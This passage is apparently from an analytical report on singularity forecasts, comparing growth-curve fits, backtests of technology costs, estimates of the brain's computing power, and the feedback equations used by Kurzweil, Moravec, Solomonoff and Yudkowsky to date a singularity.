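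A ceiling may exist even if early data cannot locate it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models growth as the product of several S-curves. It proves that when their midpoints are evenly spaced, the product keeps growing until the last midpoint has passed and then levels off, so only a new breakthrough can sustain the growth. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on energy technologies, identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating such curves.

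### What later data added

The team hoped that more data would show which curve fit best, and fifteen more years of data are now available. Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser extended the MIPS-per-dollar series to 2014. According to AI Impacts, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold about every five years from 1940 and every four years after 2000. The doubling time fell from 1.6 years to 1.2, as the faster curves predict.

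Other measurements show slower growth. The extended series implies a gain of about 3,000-fold between 2000 and 2014, while Coyle and Hampton found that processor performance rose only about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022. Prices would have had to fall more than thirtyfold to reconcile the two, so they probably cover different kinds of machine. Blok (2011), who added component prices to his web page *Trends in Computing (2011)* until January 2021, reports that the trends showed "a dramatic slowdown" by the end. Growth in disk capacity per dollar had also slowed.

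For disks and general-purpose processors, extrapolating shrinking doubling times would have given worse forecasts than extrapolating a plain exponential, which was itself too optimistic. This may not hold for chips specialized for AI.

### Backtests on 62 technologies

The 2011 test judged curves by how well they fit data the team had already seen. A backtest is stricter because it requires predicting the later part of a series from the earlier part. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) ran backtests on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each.

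They compared six formulas. Under a generalized Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The other four used annual output, delayed the effect of production by a year, or combined several causes.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the typical error (measured as a logarithm) grew by about 2.5 percentage points with each extra year ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two in the 2020 forecast to a factor of about five in the 2030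 forecast.

The two laws perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If total output doubles every two years and cost halves every four, then cost falls by 29% per doubling of output, and both laws fit the same history. Their predictions would differ if production stopped growing at its usual rate, but the database contains too few cases of that. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison and found that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually far off in the same direction. Singularity forecasts nearly always assume that progress depends on time. If Wright's law is correct, the forecast dates also depend on production continuing to grow exponentially.

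A formula by Nordhaus that combined both laws fitted past data well but made such large and erratic forecasting errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is a reason for caution about the 2011 results, which rest entirely on fits to past data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) found a similar problem with added detail in a backtest of 2,393 predictions of advances at the technological frontier between 2005 and 2023. A model with four measures of each capability's own history ranked the likely advances better in most years than a model that also included twenty product indicators.

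### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a formula for the forecast error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of each shock is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the current cost, whereas a forecast from an ordinary trend line assumes that the cost will return to the line.

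To forecast τ years ahead from m years of data, the forecaster takes the average yearly change over those m years and continues it. The expected squared error is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from new shocks piling up after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast but shrinks with more data.

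An example is a technology with K = 0.3, between Farmer and Lafond's values for transistors (0.24) and DRAM (0.38), forecast 25 years ahead from 50 years of data. The terms in the bracket are 25 and 12.5, and multiplying their sum by K² (0.09) gives 3.4. The square root is 1.84 on the natural logarithmic scale, or about 2.7 doublings. If the technology doubles every two years, it will typically reach a given level about five years earlier or later than forecast.

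Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because good and bad years come in runs. Allowing for this raises the error in the example to 3.6 doublings, or seven years. At longer horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, with K rising by about 0.76 for each unit of drift. The faster improvement nearly offsets the effect of the larger shocks on forecast dates, because a fast technology makes up a lost doubling sooner. An error of five to seven years at a 25-year horizon is therefore a reasonable guide for most fast-moving technologies, not only for one with these exact numbers.

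There are reasons to think it is still too small. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, so their forecast errors come only from technologies already known to have succeeded. Only four of the remaining 53 are hardware such as transistors and disks, and the forecasts were tested only up to 20 years ahead. They also found little sign that extreme years are more common than a normal distribution implies, but by their figures the recent jump in the contract price of memory chips is more than five standard deviations from the DRAM trend. Using yearly averages would make the jump smaller, but even a much smaller jump would be very unlikely under a normal distribution.

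### Noise compared with the choice of curve

The next table compares this error with the effect of choosing a different curve. All three curves start with a doubling time of two years, and the two faster ones begin with the same acceleration, equivalent to λ = −0.05. This acceleration is somewhat stronger than the one implied by the decline in Kurzweil's doubling times over the twentieth century. The last row applies Farmer and Lafond's formula to the exponential, allowing for runs of good and bad years.

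| | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Double exponential | 17 | 30 | 41 |
| Power function | 17 | 29 | 37 |
| Typical error from noise | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The choice of curve hardly matters when forecasting a thousandfold gain, where ordinary noise causes more error. But the curves reach a billionfold gain 23 years apart, well beyond the typical error. A forecast for a distant threshold can therefore be off by decades because of the choice of curve, even if its error bars accurately reflect the noise around that curve.

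The table also shows how exponentials can pass backtests but fail the test on century-long data. Over 20 years, the power function gives 12.3 doublings and the exponential gives 10. This difference is smaller than the typical error at that horizon, so backtests of that length would rarely detect the acceleration. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may hold only over about 50 years or less.

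Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need to detect acceleration. This observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. By their formula, detecting an acceleration equivalent to λ = −0.05 with a 5% error rate requires about 113 improvements of 10% each. Together these multiply performance nearly 50,000-fold, which takes about 24 years if performance starts out doubling every two years. Real forecasters need longer because they must estimate the pace and the acceleration from the same incomplete records.

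## How a computing trend is turned into a singularity date

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all used the human brain as the threshold that turns a growth curve into a date. They expected machines to rival people when an affordable computer could perform as many calculations per second (cps) as a brain, or some years after that. The date therefore depends on how much computing a brain does, what counts as affordable, and which event the forecaster calls the singularity.

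### How much computing a brain does

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers already knew how to program what it does. By Moravec's account, each of the million fibers in the optic nerve signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 10^9, instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

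Choosing the multiplier is the weakest step. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume gives a factor of only 1,000 and a threshold of 10^12. Moravec preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

He also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with one thirtieth of that power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support, because if the brain were a hundred times as powerful, an efficiency of one three-thousandth would sound about as plausible.

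In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book on the singularity, he estimates that simulating only what each brain region does would take about 10^16 cps. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19 cps, because each signal would then require about 1,000 calculations. He uses the lower figure for his dates.

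The most thorough estimate came later, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the research funder Open Philanthropy. He measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is an arithmetic step on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Because a computer "equivalent" to a brain is hard to define, he asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software.

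His main method is to count the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That implies 10^13 to 10^15 signals across synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he expects the brain's other processes, including learning, to fit roughly within this range.

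Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second per connection is at least 200 times the firing rate that Carlsmith finds most plausible. At one signal per second, Kurzweil's counts of neurons and connections give 10^14, the same as Moravec's figure.

Later work has given the retina method less support. Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement; for example, it anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He gives these numbers little weight because the networks may be very inefficient. He also scaled up from a network that recognizes images, using some assumptions he calls "very made-up", and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

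Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Given the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, an ideal computer using that much power could perform about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations per second. The limit is not strict because the brain might not work through ordinary operations. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

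Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at 10^21 FLOP/s, called even that an underestimate, and concluded that matching the brain is out of reach this century. *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, treats the question as open. It objects that today's most brain-like algorithms need so much computation partly because nobody has invested in running them efficiently.

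### What each date refers to

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains why his predicted dates changed so much. In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated a threshold of 10^12. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could reach it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by linking a million of Intel's new processors. No such project appeared, so by the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach the threshold in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s his first retina calculation gave 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he raised the threshold to 10^14 and lowered the price to $1,000. His date was still the 2020s, or about 2030, because computing costs had fallen faster than he expected.

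His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over those 25 years, while the price he allowed for the machine fell more than a millionfold, so most of the delay came from the price. All these dates are for hardware only. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expects robots running on computers with the same 10^14 instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after that hardware becomes cheap.

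Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no calculation, but he described a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where researchers had argued about the brain's computing power. Most of them accepted Moravec's view that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. Counting from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range.

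One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap closes in 2007 and the second in 2042. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, the singularity might never happen. He kept the 2005 to 2030 window in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

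Kurzweil's two main dates are 2029 and 2045. He expects that in 2029 a computer will pass a valid Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules much stricter than usual. He expects the singularity in 2045, which *A singularity q + a* (2005) defines as the year when the machine intelligence created that year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

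| Forecaster | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 2020s | $1,000 buys 10^14 instructions per second |
| Moravec | by 2050 | Robots start to rival human intelligence |
| Vinge | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence |
| Kurzweil | 2023 | $1,000 buys 10^16 cps |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | A computer passes a strict Turing test |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | One year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 |

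Vinge and Kurzweil therefore disagree much less than their singularity dates suggest, because Kurzweil applies the word "singularity" to a later stage of machine progress. The latest year in Vinge's window is only one year after Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, and both expect machines to move beyond that level soon after reaching it.

### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his data on twentieth-century computers:

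log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power 0, which gives 1, so the right side is 6 − 11 = −5. A thousand dollars then bought 10^−5 cps, or about one calculation a day. For 2000, the right side is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, or 2.5 billion cps. For 2023, the exponent of 3.4 is 1.23 and 3.4^1.23 is 4.505, so the right side is 27.03 − 11, or just over 16. This corresponds to about 10^16 cps, Kurzweil's estimate for one brain.

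He then takes the human race to be ten billion brains, or 10^26 cps. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2049, and one cent buys the 10^16 cps of a single brain in about 2037.

The doubling time in the formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000, 0.9 in 2023 and 0.7 in 2045. The values after 2000 also depend on a change in what counts as a calculation. In 2001 Kurzweil said they assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that this assumption brings the dates forward by about six years. This agrees with the formula, which reaches 10^18, a hundred times his threshold, in late 2028. On ordinary processors, his 2023 milestone would therefore have been due around 2029, even if the rest of his forecast held.

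Kurzweil has not always followed the formula. In the question-and-answer piece, he says that 10^16 cps will cost around $1,000 by 2020, but the appendix published the same year gives the date as 2023.

### How he reaches 2045

Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, four years before the date the formula gives for 10^26 cps. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers made in one year will supply at least 10^26 cps, as much as all human brains. Kurzweil doesn't call this the singularity, because he thinks the change will not yet be profound enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps, so one year's production will supply a billion times the computing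 capacity of all human brains.

The 2045 date thus comes from rounder numbers than those the formula gives. For 2045 the formula gives 10^24.4 cps for $1,000, about a fortieth of the 10^26 required. For the early 2030s it gives roughly 10^19, a hundred times the book's figure of 10^17. Going from 10^17 in 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 would take thirty doublings in thirteen years, or about one every five months. Kurzweil also puts yearly production in the early 2030s at 10^26 to 10^29 cps, and only the top of that range is consistent with both the formula and the mid-2040s figure.

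A bigger problem is the choice of a billion times all human brains as the threshold. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines that match all human brains would not already transform the world, and suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. Even for someone who accepts the curve and the brain estimate, the choice of threshold can move the singularity date by 23 years. Under Kurzweil's formula, with $1 trillion of spending a year, yearly production would match all human brains in 2026, exceed them a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2042 and a billionfold in 2049.

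Kurzweil's description of the event has also changed. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he says people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes a merger that extends human minds "many millions-fold". Both describe an expansion of human intelligence rather than a year's production of computers, but the date has remained 2045.

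AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil wants to compare all machine computing with all human computing, but counts only the machines made in one year. This mistake is minor as long as computers last just a few years.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Kurzweil argues that changing the brain estimate by orders of magnitude would shift the forecast by only "a relatively small number of years". To test this, the table gives the year in which $1,000 buys each amount of computing, first on his formula and then with a constant doubling time that starts from the formula's value for 2000.

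| Threshold (cps) | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2017 | 2015 | 2031 | 2038 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 2020 | 2019 | 2037 | 2047 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2023 | 2022 | 2044 | 2055 |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil, detailed simulation) | 2031 | 2032 | 2064 | 2080 |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 2037 | 2039 | 2077 | 2096 |
| 10^26 (all human brains) | 2049 | 2055 | 2110 | 2138 |

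Kurzweil's claim that the threshold hardly matters assumes very fast growth in computing power. Under the formula, raising the threshold a thousandfold, from 10^16 to 10^19, moves the date only from 2023 to 2031. The same change delays the date by 20 years if computing power doubles every two years, and by 25 if it doubles every two and a half. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 gives dates that span 13 years under the formula and 27 with two-year doubling. Since 2000, the performance of general-purpose processors has doubled only about every three years.

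The doubling time affects the forecast date more than any reasonable disagreement about the brain's computing capacity. With a threshold of 10^16, changing the doubling time from one year to two delays the date by 22 years. With annual doubling, the threshold would have to be about four million times higher to cause the same delay.

The acceleration that Kurzweil emphasizes barely changes the date of the brain milestone, 10^16. His formula reaches it a year later than constant annual doubling would, because its doubling time starts above one year and only later falls below it. For 10^26, the acceleration brings the date forward by six years. His early dates therefore depend mainly on annual doubling, which Gray and Nordhaus also found for the years after 1985, and much less on the disputed claim that growth is double exponential.

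The table also shows why Moravec and Kurzweil both expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in the 2020s, although their thresholds differ a hundredfold. Moravec set a lower threshold but assumed slower growth. On Kurzweil's curve, a $1,000 machine would have reached Moravec's threshold in 2017. Dettmers's view that the brain is out of reach this century also depends on slow growth as well as a high threshold, at least for a $1,000 machine, because on Kurzweil's formula such a machine would reach even 10^21 in 2037.

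Changing the price has the same effect as changing the threshold. A $1 million machine reaches 10^16 when $1,000 buys 10^13. The formula gives 2013 for this, compared with 2023 for a $1,000 machine. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense only if it cost less than a person. Grace could not fully make sense of this. An employee in a rich country costs far more than $1,000 a year, so a company could profit from a much more expensive machine. With two-year doubling, allowing $100,000 instead of $1,000 makes the date 13 years earlier.

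### What $1,000 buys

By Kurzweil's own later figures, computing fell short of the 2023 milestone. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every 16 months. Under his formula, the gain by 2023 should have been about 220,000-fold. If the formula was right for 2005, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^14 cps in 2023, a twentieth of his estimate for a brain.

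A factor of twenty is not a large error for an 18-year forecast, but it comes with a much longer delay to the later milestone. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 16 months, it will reach 10^16 cps in about 2029, six years late, but 10^26 cps only in about 2073, nearly thirty years after 2045. Catching up by 2045 would take a doubling every seven months from 2023 on. Extra spending could not make up the difference, because world economic output is only about a hundred times the $1 trillion that Kurzweil assumed. He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", which may be true of AI itself but not of the computing trend from which he derived the date.

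Other measures of what $1,000 buys depend heavily on the chip and on the precision of the arithmetic. Carlsmith's example in 2020 was Nvidia's V100, a data-center chip that performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. That is 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, a hundredth of the formula's value for that year. Consumer cards are much cheaper for the same speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 at $1,999, is rated at about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and roughly a tenth of that on 16-bit numbers. For $1,000, that is about 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second at 4 bits or 2 × 10^14 at 16 bits.

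Both figures are above Moravec's threshold and below Kurzweil's, and Carlsmith's best guess lies between them. Moravec's forecast that cheap machines would reach his threshold in the 2020s was therefore a good one.

Moravec's forecast for memory has not come true. He put the brain's memory at one byte per synapse, or 100 million megabytes, and expected computers to keep a ratio of about one megabyte of memory to every million instructions per second, so a machine with the speed of a brain would also have its memory. But at the contract price that TechRadar reported for September 2026, 100 million megabytes of DRAM would cost about $2.4 million. Disks with the same capacity would cost under $3,000, but they are far too slow to supply data at the speed of the processor. The memory a machine needs to match a person is as uncertain as the speed it needs, but $1,000 does not buy a computer that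 meets both of Moravec's thresholds.

### Does hardware bring the software?

A computer as fast as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. Moravec heard the strongest version of this objection as a student, from his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy held in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough, and joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, a chart of computing power cannot be used to predict when machines will think.

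Moravec replied that AI had historically improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster computers. Their computers had stayed near one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for decades, and their robots' abilities had changed little. When the computers reached 100 MIPS in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances. Programs that read printed text also improved as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS they relied on rules that programmers wrote for the parts of each letter, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. These cases suggest that many ideas were useless until computers were fast enough, but they can't prove that faster hardware alone was sufficient, since researchers were also having new ideas.

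Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. Researchers would first scan thin slices of a frozen brain, and by about 2030 send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record a living one. According to AI Impacts' summary of the book, he argues that scanner resolution and the size of brain databases double about every year, and that working models closely follow the data. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he says researchers will finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029.

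The step from data to understanding is the weak point, because nobody knows how many discoveries it takes to explain a brain. Collecting more data each year therefore doesn't give a finishing date. Kurzweil compares brain scanning to the human genome project, which finished slightly early after critics had expected it to take thousands of years, but that project had a known number of letters to read. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never measures the growth of understanding in years, as he does for hardware, so he cannot show that the two will be ready together. In 2024 neuroscientists published a map of all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many, and a map is still far from a working model.

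Today's AI software mostly came from training. Programmers design a neural network, based only loosely on the brain, and an algorithm then adjusts its connections over a huge number of examples. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write. Training answers much of McCarthy's objection, because enough hardware can replace some of the missing theory.

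Kurzweil's history of neural networks supports this. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed him a single-layer network, which failed when letters changed size, and told him that more layers would solve the problem. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone had, and most researchers ignored the approach until the mid-2010s. By Kurzweil's count, the price-performance of computing improved 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. The approach started to work once computers were powerful enough, although it also needed better training methods and data from the internet.

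Kurzweil also described this route. In 2001 he expected people to train massively parallel neural networks to understand language, and to have computers read all of the world's literature from the 2010s on. This is close to how companies now build language models. He ranked it below copying the brain, which he called the most compelling route, but training on text succeeded first.

Training also changes which threshold matters. A network must run many times during training, so building one takes far more computing than using it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about five million games. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many. Moravec foresaw the difference in 1998, when he imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would process large training sets and copy the results into every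 machine sold.

He did not apply this to his own price limit. In the same paper he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. One reason is that the owner can copy the result. A company that serves millions of customers with one trained model can spend billions of dollars on the machine that trains it. Kurzweil puts the speed of a 2023 Google system at 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 26,000 times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. (He calls the system a virtual machine, but the figure must be for a cluster of thousands of chips.) Vinge expected thinking machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, and this looks sound if it refers to the machines used for training.

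The first capable systems therefore arrived before $1,000 could buy a brain's worth of computing. By 2024, models could write essays, pass bar exams and write code from plain instructions, while $1,000 bought about a twentieth of the computing Kurzweil had thought necessary and nobody had reverse-engineered the brain. This makes his 2029 date look much better than it did in 2005, but it weakens the calculation he used to support it, because if a computer passes his Turing test on time, neither the $1,000 price nor brain scans will have determined the timing.

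## Models in which progress speeds up further progress

A forecaster who extends a growth curve for decades needs a reason to expect the growth to continue. The usual reason is feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so progress in computing speeds up further progress. Several forecasters have written this idea as a differential equation, a formula for how fast a quantity changes at each moment. Small differences between their equations determine whether growth stays exponential, becomes double exponential or reaches infinity on a definite date.

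### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil writes W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for computing power per unit of cost. His first model makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. (The c's are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W changes.) Together they give

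dW/dt = c₁c₂W

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so both knowledge and computing power follow an ordinary exponential.

To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds the resources N that society spends on computing and assumes that they also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, so its growth rate is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

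W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

All the acceleration in this model comes from the rising resources. If spending levels off, growth becomes exponential again, at the rate it has reached by then.

Kurzweil's other route to a double exponential uses the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, had proposed that a network of n users is worth n² times a constant. Kurzweil thinks this is too much, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. He takes the value to each user as log n and the total as n log n, and then gives knowledge a term of the same form:

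dW/dt = W + W ln W

Substituting u = ln W gives du/dt = 1 + u, whose solution is u = Ce^t − 1. The exact solution is therefore W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting level. Kurzweil prints W = exp(e^t), which solves du/dt = u, the equation without its first term. The error matters little, since with C = 1 the two formulas differ only by a constant factor of about 2.7.

It is less clear why a formula for the value of a network should describe the growth of knowledge. Kurzweil says only that the extra term "appears to be" of this form, after noting that the trends match a double exponential. He seems to have chosen the term to fit the curve, and if so, it can't be evidence for the curve.

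The assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power is also doubtful. In the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks how much development of the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998. Kurzweil's assumption implies that they would gain only as much knowledge each year as engineers did in 1998. Yudkowsky considers a very similar answer, that they would add only as many transistors per year as in 1998, and calls it "way off base". Much of the work is the engineers' own thinking, which has not become faster.

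### Where infinity comes in

Kurzweil also examines the equation dW/dt = W^a. If a is greater than 1, dividing both sides by W^a and integrating gives

W^(1−a) = (a − 1)(T − t)

where T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the right side shrinks to zero. Because the exponent on the left is negative, W must then become infinite, which is a finite-time singularity. If knowledge is doubling every two years at the start, the wait is about 2.9/(a − 1) years. That is 2.9 years for a = 2 and far longer for a close to 1, as with the power function that Nagy's team fitted.

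If Metcalfe's n² is applied to knowledge in the same way as Kurzweil's n log n, then a = 2 and the model produces a singularity. Whether knowledge becomes infinite therefore depends on how much people gain from a larger network, which is disputed.

Kurzweil rejects the singular equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. The first reason would also rule out a permanent double exponential, though at a later date. The second is weak because Nagy's team found that the computing data were not enough to distinguish the two curves.

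In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed, more optimistically, that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so V = exp(W). When a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, this gives an ordinary Moore's law. When computers do all the work, V follows a hyperbola. In his most realistic case, people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Growth then looks exponential for a long time but still ends in a singularity. If Moravec is right, decades of steady exponential growth are no evidence against a later singularity.

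Moravec himself called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He weakened the assumption step by step and was surprised by how long the model kept producing a singularity. It still did at V = W² and stopped only at V = W.

Few growth patterns lie between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which is a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a general test for an equation dA/dt = f(A), where A is the capability of an AI system. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and there is a singularity if the sum of these times, up to infinite capability, is finite. If f(A) is A log A, there is no singularity and growth is double exponential, while A log A log(log A) gives a triple exponential. Raising the last factor of either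 function to any power above one produces a singularity. Economists usually assume f(A) = A^r, which leaves out these intermediate cases, so in their models any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

### Researchers that run on computers

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, had already put AI researchers into such a model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, writes c for the size of the computer science community, counting people and equivalent machines together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when the community is still entirely human. His two equations are

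dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first says that the community grows by as much computing as it can buy with yearly spending R. The second says that the price of computing falls faster the more researchers there are. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of c, and substituting that back gives

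dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² term produces a singularity for any positive R. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff finds that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. For R = 0.1 he gets 11.11 years, and for R = 0.01, 21.51 years. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the singularity by only about 17 years, because falling prices soon make up for the smaller budget.

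Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. If the price halved every four years, 10,000 such machines would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point about 11 years later, in 2036. He didn't believe in the infinity, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer apply, but he did expect the scientific community to grow to at least 100 times its size within those 11 years. He thought the weak point was the continued fall in the price of computing, which had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies.

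Yudkowsky made a simpler version of the argument in 1996. The economist Robin Hanson quoted it on a mailing list in order to dispute it, and Hanson's reply (1996) preserves the wording. Computing power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are programs running on the computers, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, after which the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, then three:

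2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum is four years because the researchers get faster computers only when each doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, the a = 2 case above would apply and the wait would be 2.9 years.

Hanson objected that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Yudkowsky (1998) largely accepted this. He wrote that the scenario "does not describe a plausible situation", since nothing justified an endless constant doubling time or the assumption that AIs would match human researchers exactly. He still defended it as a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. But it is a minimum only if it doesn't also leave out things that would slow progress.

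Yudkowsky's sum assumes no diminishing returns, so the thirtieth doubling takes no more thought than the first. It also assumes that only thinking takes time, so nobody waits for a factory or an experiment.

### Diminishing returns in chip research

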